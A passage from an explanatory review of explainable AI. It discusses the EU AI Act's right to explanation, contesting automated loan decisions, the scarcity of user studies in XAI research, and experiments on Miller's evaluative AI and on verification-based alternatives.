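| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | Not postponed, but its practical effect is uncertain |

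It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. Its starting date is the Act's general one, 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 itself if they had wanted it delayed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention the article.

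Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps using the same scoring system might therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 86 is most useful where a person makes the final decision, since the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so the GDPR right can cover some of these cases too. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

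In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a broad reading of the right. It wants explanations to reveal whether a company has broken the AI Act, for instance by failing to provide effective human oversight, so that consumers can complain to the authorities. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse. BEUC is a lobby group and its proposals go well beyond the article's wording, but they agree with the Court's reasoning that an explanation has to help people exercise their rights.

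None of these laws goes as far as Rudin's proposal to forbid a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Article 14 also depends on the assumption that people who can interpret a system's output will notice when it is wrong, but the experiments give reason to doubt this. The hospital clinicians who saw heat maps from a biased model did little better than those who did not.

### Relying on a decision and contesting it

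DARPA wanted explanations to help users decide how far to rely on a machine. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act are meant to help the same kind of user. A person refused a loan needs grounds to object, not help deciding how far to trust the model.

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant mainly because of two missed payments, and those payments belong to another customer with the same name. If the bank tells her that missed payments counted against her, she can spot the mistake. The same explanation could convince the loan officer, since missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. The officer would benefit more from a warning that the bank's records often confuse people with common names, or that the model does badly on applicants like this one. The applicant could use such a warning too, but it would not tell her what had gone wrong in her case.

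People also need different information for different objections. BEUC cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, while someone with a right not to suffer discrimination has to see which factors the decision used. A counterfactual explanation can leave this information out. A lender could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with £4,000 more income, even if the model would also have accepted her had she been a man. She would learn what to change, but she would not learn that she could sue.

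The bank usually wants its officers to rely on the model appropriately, so it has a reason to give them honest explanations. It has less reason to help an applicant win a complaint against it, and it avoids trouble if an explanation persuades her to accept a wrong refusal.

An experiment on contestability would therefore have to measure how well people contest decisions, rather than the quality of the decisions they make. Researchers could plant errors in half of a set of loan files, assign volunteers to act as the applicants, and vary the explanation they receive. The researchers would then count how many wrong refusals the volunteers contested on the right grounds, and how many sound refusals they contested without good reason.

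## The place of research on human–machine cooperation in the field

Experiments that test explanations on people make up a small part of explainable AI research, though how small depends on the counting method. Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian for three months to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers, for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). The search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". Three people scored each of the 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

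That percentage is a lower limit. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers, and their narrower search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". If 5% of the unchecked papers had also tested explanations on people, the total would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the true figure would be only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found tests with users in one out of five. By all of these estimates, most papers don't include such tests.

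The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

Another review, by the psychologist Robert Hoffman, looked at what the explanations contain. According to a summary by Afroogh and colleagues, he started from 165 articles and kept 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 that generated explanations. He sorted these into seven levels, from systems that only point out surface features of the input to those that adapt to the user in an exchange. Most systems were at the lower levels or were not interactive, and adaptive systems were the rarest. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), the paper on the scoring method, likewise describes many explanations as "just clues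 or hints" about the model.

Afroogh and colleagues add that the highest level contributes most to users' understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an earlier account of the scale, more cautiously says that the levels reflect how complex the user's reasoning can become, and that a higher-level explanation may work no better than a lower-level one. The review is therefore good evidence of what developers build but weaker evidence of what helps people.

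Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Some want psychologists to help design and test the explanations that computer scientists produce. Others want to redefine explanation around the people who need it. A third group wants machines to do something other than explain their recommendations.

### Psychology and testing for technical methods

The most modest of these proposals would not change the field's aim. Computer scientists would continue to explain models, and research on cooperation would provide experiments to check whether a method works and theories of how people understand explanations. DARPA's psychology team had this role. Suh and colleagues defend it by comparison with drug companies, which would not sell a drug without clinical trials, however well their chemists understood the biology. They accept that some papers don't need user tests, such as those that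 use explanations to discover a scientific principle, because experts can check the principle directly.

If this view is right, explanations should improve decisions more after developers have revised them with the help of psychology and user tests. The meta-analyses found that explanations added almost nothing on average, but they don't settle this question because they did not compare revised explanations with unrevised ones. A direct test would compare one model's first explanations with versions revised after several rounds of testing.

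One objection is that technical researchers mostly ignore what social science offers them. In 2017 Tim Miller and two colleagues urged the field to draw on social science and to test its claims, after finding no empirical tests in 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected cite that paper. Six of those 11 tested their method on people, about the same share as among the other selected papers.

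A deeper objection is that designers test a system under their own assumptions about who will use it and how. The designers of SalesCorp's pricing tool assumed that one seller would work with one machine. They could have tested its explanations on hundreds of individual sellers without learning that sellers set prices in teams.

### Explaining as a joint activity

In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) start by asking "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger need different explanations of the same self-driving car, so Ehsan and Riedl want researchers to study the recipient's values, relationships and workplace before choosing a method. They also want designers to examine their own assumptions and involve users in the design. In their view, an explanation gives people useful information in an accessible form and need not reveal precisely how the model works.

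The main example is a program that learned to play *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The researchers asked 60 people to play the game and explain each move aloud, which produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. They then trained a neural network to translate the game's state and the program's move into a sentence of the kind a human player might say. One version of the network received only the small area around the frog that the program used. The other received the whole screen, so its sentences could mention things the program had not used to choose its move.

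Participants watched videos of the game with both kinds of sentence. Where the context allowed, they preferred the more detailed sentences, which the whole-screen version was meant to produce, because they wanted to form a stable idea of how the program behaved. But if a sentence mentions a distant log that the program cannot detect, the viewer may expect the program to avoid such dangers. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that the method gives up an accurate view of the program's decisions in exchange for speed.

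The best objection to redefining explanation by what people find useful is that they may find false explanations useful, at least until they rely on them. This objection does not apply to everything human-centred researchers propose. For example, SalesCorp's record of colleagues' decisions could not misdescribe the pricing model, because it contained no claims about how the model worked.

The German research centre TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", develops a related idea on a larger scale. It brings together more than 60 researchers from computer science, linguistics, psychology, sociology and other fields at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. They treat an explanation as something that the explainer and the recipient construct together. The recipient should help decide what the explanation is for and where it goes next, as people do when they interrupt, ask for an example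 or say that they already know something.

In the first phase, from 2021 to 2025, the centre's researchers studied how people explain things to each other in everyday conversations and how understanding develops as they talk. They also built the first systems that adapt an explanation step by step to the user. They found that people need different explanations, and that one person's needs can change within a conversation. A loan officer might first ask which inputs mattered, then notice an odd one and ask where the data came from. A fixed list of the model's most important features would answer only the first question.

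The second phase began in March 2026 and runs until 2029. It focuses on context, which includes the user's professional role, the task, the rules that apply and what the user and the system have already discussed. The researchers want systems to work out the relevant context together with the user, an approach they call social XAI. One of the two new projects uses conversation analysis to study how people get explanations from chatbots such as ChatGPT. The other tries to adapt language models to detect what a user has understood and what remains unclear.

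TRR 318 sums up its first phase by saying that explanations work only if they take the recipient's perspective into account. This claim is probably too strong if it means that an explanation must adapt during use, because factory inspectors in one experiment did better with heat maps and no dialogue. A more precise prediction is that people will make better decisions when they can steer an explanation than when they receive the same information in a fixed form. A test of this prediction should include cases where the machine is wrong, because a system that learns what convinces a particular person could also become better at persuading that person to accept its mistakes.

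### Evidence for and against a person's own ideas

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) no longer thinks that better explanations of recommendations will be enough. He asks the reader to imagine two friends. Bluster always says what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, without giving an answer. Current decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller wants them to resemble Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

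His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The tool examines an image and rules out unlikely conditions, leaving perhaps three of seven.
2. The doctor chooses one to consider, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
3. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding, and its position on the back) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
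4. The doctor does the same for any other condition and makes the diagnosis.

Miller bases part of his case on research into expert judgement. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does little to help people find such evidence.

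Miller limits the proposal to decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He also regards it as a form of explainable AI, since existing explanation methods can supply the evidence, but he wants to replace the aim of justifying the machine's answer. He raises two objections himself: people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options takes more mental effort than judging one.

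### Experiments on Miller's proposal

Miller was one of the researchers who first tested the idea. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They measured the evidence that a feature x gives for an option h with a formula known as the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given any other option) ]

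Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the others. A fireplace then has a weight of log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. Having no fireplace has a weight of log(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.7.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

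| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the recommendation alone led people to follow fewer wrong answers, but it also made them miss many right ones. People given evidence on every option recovered most of those right answers without following more wrong ones. The gap between the first two rows is 8 points with a recommendation and 22 points with evidence on every option. The third group was therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, an ability that synergy requires and that most explanations have failed to produce.

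The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right about 90% of houses and people agreed with it at the same rates, those who saw recommendations would be right at least 74% of the time, and those who saw evidence on every option at most 73%. Evidence can also mislead, because it comes from the same model. For one house with a high price, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone who saw evidence on every option chose medium.

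A later experiment did not reproduce the improvement. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some participants could press buttons to see SHAP evidence for and against. They had the worst average error score of the five groups, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people with no help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. (Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.) The differences were not statistically significant, and with four estimates per person the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only 57 of the 91 people who had the buttons opened the evidence in every round, which supports Miller's first worry.

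In the most recent test, accuracy again did not differ significantly. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. They separated two aspects of each person's answers:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is how often the person says yes when the theme is present, F is how often they say yes when it is absent, and Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone with an H of 70% and an F of 30% has a sensitivity of 1.05 and a threshold of 0. Someone with rates of 84% and 50% is about as sensitive (0.99) but has a threshold of −0.50, so they say yes on less evidence and make more false accusations.

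Recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying yes by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on the starting point and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Participants were initially very reluctant to say yes (estimated baseline 1.16), so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but they tested lay people who differed in their knowledge of the task.

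In a related experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergencies with injured children. The clinicians had to decide quickly whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with an AI summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation as with no AI. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly from each other.

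The recommendation probably does not account for the whole advantage. It appeared only at the end of each case, after many clinicians had decided. Among final answers given before it appeared, 64% were right in the recommendation condition and 55% in the summary condition, although both groups had seen the same display until then. The summary also listed facts about the patient without arguing for or against the clinician's own idea, so the experiment tested something similar to Miller's proposal but not the proposal itself. Miller intended the proposal for accountable experts with time to compare options, and none of these four experiments gave such experts evidence on their own hypotheses.

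*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) is an 18-month hospital study of a Norwegian team whose model predicts cerebral palsy from short videos of infants. Attempts to explain the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust it once a simple graph let them examine a prediction and compare it with their own assessment. But the study covered only three clinicians and nine infants. The team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the study could not test whether the model improved their decisions.

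Evidence can also mean material that exists independently of the model. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the documents behind each verdict. They rated these documents as the most useful information, whether or not they also had a written explanation and whether or not the AI was right. In a pilot study, people had focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its verdict. A fact-checker can use a document to catch the model's mistake. The weights in the house-price experiment, however, came from the model itself, and adding them up would reproduce its hidden recommendation.

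### Verifying outputs instead of explaining models

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of about 50 researchers, argued in February 2026 that the field should stop trying to explain black boxes to the people who use them. They propose that experts in each domain test an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades based on clinical evidence, although nobody fully understands how it works.

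They criticize post-hoc explanations meant to give users the right amount of trust in complex models, which is a narrower target than the phrase "beyond explainable AI" suggests. They do not object to interpretable models, so a bank that followed their advice could still use an additive model and let its officers read the curves. They also want specialists to keep studying the insides of neural networks, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

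Part of their conclusion follows from their definitions. They define explainable AI as the use of a second model, or of scores for the inputs, to explain a black box. If the second model were completely faithful, they say, the first would no longer count as a black box. By this definition, every explanation is unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness before anyone tests it. The definition leaves out counterfactual explanations, which a bank can check exactly.

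Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite an experiment in which hospital clinicians were less accurate when they saw a biased model's advice with heat maps. Clinicians who saw the biased advice without heat maps did no better, so the experiment does not show that the explanations did harm.

If their proposal is right, people who use a verified system without explanations will decide at least as well as people who also get explanations. The meta-analyses are consistent with this, but nobody in those experiments received a certificate. The closest evidence concerns professional backing, and it is mixed. Customers of a German bank followed an AI's advice more often when a banker backed it, mainly because they felt more comfortable. A certificate might likewise make people accept more of a system's outputs, whether right or wrong.

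A dangerous model can also pass a test based on outcomes. A pneumonia model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk, for example, would pass a test on past patients. Researchers discovered that pattern by reading a model's rules. Experts might also have caught it by checking individual predictions against medical knowledge, which Afroogh and colleagues count as a form of verification. But a doctor who has to check every prediction that way needs to know what to look for.

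Verification also works less well where the right answer comes late or never, as in lending. A bank could certify that its model was right on 90% of past loans, but an officer could not use the certificate to identify which new applications the model had judged wrongly, and an applicant could not use it to discover that the bank had recorded someone else's missed payments as hers.
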